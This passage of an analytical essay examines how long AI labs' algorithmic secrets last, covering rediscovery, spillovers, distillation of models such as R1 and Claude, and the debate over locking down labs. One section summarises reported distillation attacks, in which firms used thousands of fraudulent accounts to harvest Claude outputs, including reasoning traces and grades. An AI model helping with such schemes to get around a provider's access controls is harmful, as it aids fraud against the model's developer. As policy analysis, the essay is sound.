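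A secret can lose its value even if small companies can't overtake large ones, because a rival only has to find the same method or a different one that saves as much compute. Suppose rivals with equal compute have a constant chance of finding one each month and take six months on average. A secret that cuts the compute needed to a third then gives an average lead of 4.7 months, and one that cuts it to a tenth gives only 5.8. If rivals take two years on average, the leads are 7.7 and 13.4 months.

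### How much do rivals learn from the leader?

Economists call knowledge that reaches other firms a spillover. It can travel through gossip, staff who change jobs, or researchers who piece a method together from public information. Epoch AI also describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one company's success convinces others that a goal is achievable, so they put far more effort into it. Epoch AI's main examples are the developers who followed o1 and the small team that copied AlphaFold 2.

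Epoch AI has heard a rumour, only "through word of mouth", that Anthropic reproduced o1's method in about two weeks. If the rumour is true, hiding the method gained OpenAI almost nothing against a well-equipped rival after the announcement, though keeping the work secret until then may have gained it a good deal.

Epoch AI doubts that knowledge spillovers can make up for a tenfold gap in compute, for three reasons. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them the cost of research. And the leaders also learn from what their rivals publish.

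The last reason is the weakest. A company that is behind can learn more from the leader than the leader can learn from it, and the leader benefits only from ideas it hasn't already had. The economic evidence is also inconclusive. Epoch AI cites a finding that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, but concedes that market value is not directly comparable with a model's performance.

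### What can rivals learn from the leader's outputs?

A rival can get around a secret recipe by training a student model on the text that a teacher model writes, because the student learns from the results of the recipe. Most people now call this distillation. In the strict sense, distillation means training the student on all the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, but outsiders usually see only the text.

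DeepSeek demonstrated this by training smaller Qwen models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. (Epoch AI classes this as the strict form, but DeepSeek describes ordinary training on written examples, which a rival could copy.) The students did as follows on AIME, on a collection of competition problems called MATH, and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each:

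| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student still solved most of the MATH problems, but it scored only nine points above guessing on GPQA. Distillation into a small model seems to preserve narrow skills much better than broad knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that the students needed several times less pretraining compute for a given GPQA score, and orders of magnitude less for a given MATH score.

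There is less evidence on general ability. People preferred GPT-5's answers to those of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, only about 56% of the time, although mini did much worse on some tests. Based on cases like this, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold. It thinks this narrows a tenfold gap but doesn't close it.

Distillation also can't put a rival ahead, because the teacher model has to exist first. The leader can keep its best model private for a while, though it can't sell that model in the meantime. A company that wants a strong reasoning model probably still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

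### Anthropic's accusation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale. Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, said the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had traced the accounts to them through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other firms.

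Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Epoch AI guesses that each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, which would give MiniMax about 130 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 billion and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. For comparison, the smaller models distilled from R1 were trained on about 4 billion. If the guess is roughly right, MiniMax collected enough text to improve its models substantially, but DeepSeek seems to have collected too little to explain much of its success.

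But DeepSeek's requests may have been more useful than you would guess from their number. According to Anthropic, some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others asked it to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax, whose campaign was under way when Anthropic released a new model, moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. So a rival can start learning from a new product within a day of its release.

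Anthropic concluded that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models. It has a stake in that conclusion because it supports export controls, and the companies' progress would otherwise suggest that the controls don't work. Toner, who was more cautious, told the senators that public information doesn't show how much distillation helps Chinese companies. She said it is unlikely to be the main reason they follow so quickly.

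In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cite an estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven months to the American lead. At 4.1-fold growth a year, seven months corresponds to a 2.3-fold saving in compute, or about fourfold if everyone shares other improvements. This agrees with Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving. But the seven-month estimate comes from the American AI industry, which has an interest in a high figure because it would benefit from government help against distillation.

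Chips still matter despite distillation. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation takes advanced chips, and Fist and colleagues add that a small student gains less from a large teacher. The results for R1's students support the latter claim.

### The case for protecting algorithms

Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that American companies were giving away their most valuable asset, their secrets. Aschenbrenner expected the secrets developed over the following years to be worth as much to China as having 10 to 100 times more compute. By comparison, he guessed that export controls on chips made compute perhaps three times more expensive for Chinese companies.

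He assumed that better methods cut the compute needed about threefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage would require that rivals know none of the leader's last two years of improvements and have found nothing as good themselves. A hundredfold advantage would require the same for four years of improvements. If each improvement stays secret for only six months, the leader is 1.7 times more efficient than its rivals, which is worth about five months.

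Aschenbrenner also predicted that the gap between companies would grow much wider now that the leading ones had stopped publishing, unless their secrets leaked immediately. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the leaders. This could mean that the secrets leaked, as he had warned, or that rivals found the methods themselves, in which case better security would have achieved little.

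Aschenbrenner thinks companies can keep such secrets. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the leading companies' secrets, but that probably only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. He compares AI companies with quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an hour's conversation could destroy a firm's advantage. The comparison is useful, but trading firms don't sell the public access to their strategies the way AI companies sell access to their models. Trading firms can also stop people who leave from joining a competitor for a time, which California law makes very difficult for the AI companies based there.

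His historical example is stronger. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. Walther Bothe then measured graphite incorrectly in Germany, and the Germans, who had no correct figure to compare his with, chose heavy water instead. Historians dispute how much the mistake mattered, but the case shows how withholding one number can keep a rival from discovering an error.

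Theft does happen. Toner lists a 2023 break-in to OpenAI's internal messages and the January 2026 conviction of Linwei Ding, who took confidential files from Google, many about its TPU chips. Aschenbrenner, citing the indictment, reports that Ding copied the material into a note-taking program and turned the notes into PDFs. We can't tell from either case how much better anyone's models became as a result.

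### The case against

The main objection is that secrets don't last long enough to be worth protecting. Fist and colleagues write that policy can durably control who gets large amounts of compute, but not who gets algorithms or training data. Their proposals for extending the American lead cover chips, distillation, stolen model weights and electricity, but include no separate measure for algorithms.

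Strong protection also restricts how researchers work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security. The lower ones are close to normal good practice. The highest, meant to stop the most capable states, bans remote work on sensitive insights, restricts travel and may require staff to live on site. It also divides researchers into groups that can't share their most sensitive work with each other, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

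The 20 experts who advised the RAND study disagreed about whether such measures were worth it, though most on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would have serious drawbacks. Only one of them was listed as an expert in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge the threat than the damage to research.

Aschenbrenner argues that slowing research by 10% is better than letting rivals steal everything. But that assumes rivals would get everything at once without strict security. If strict security makes secrets last 12 months instead of six, the choice is much closer. He is more convincing when he argues that companies won't choose the right level of security themselves, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its American competitors, while the whole country benefits from the secrets it protects.

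A different objection is that protection could do harm by working too well. Jordan argues in *Peter Jordan's quick takes* that if nobody could steal a trained model, the first company or country to build a sufficiently powerful one could dominate everyone else, while if anyone could steal it, there would be little profit in building it. This short forum post describes two extremes and concerns stolen models more than stolen methods, but it shows that someone could think secrecy works and still oppose it.

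Both sides would learn most from knowing how long secrets last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years. Hardly any protection is worthwhile if secrets last two weeks, but the lower end of Aschenbrenner's range becomes plausible if they last two years.

### Why secrecy is hard to measure

The best-kept secrets are missing from the data. Suppose a company has ten secrets, of which eight leak after three months and two never leak. An outsider can study only the eight, and will conclude that secrets last three months. Chester Moore Hall kept his achromatic lens secret for about 30 years, and historians know this only because the secret eventually came out. Barnett's list of 36 innovations also leaves out any innovations that are still secret.

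Statistics on model performance don't measure how much secrecy adds to a lead. The developer effects in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* include advantages that are not secret, and they can miss secrets. If a company's secret leaks within weeks, the regression will count most of the gain as shared progress.

No published study appears to include secrecy as a variable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to estimate how much the owner of an insight would lose if it were stolen. A proper test would need the date a company first used a method, the date each rival first used it or something equally good, and how much compute each had at the time. Most of those dates are available only from the companies, though researchers who have worked at several of them could supply some. The closest thing to a natural experiment is OpenAI's delay in publishing GPT-3,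 and nobody has worked out how many months it set OpenAI's rivals back.
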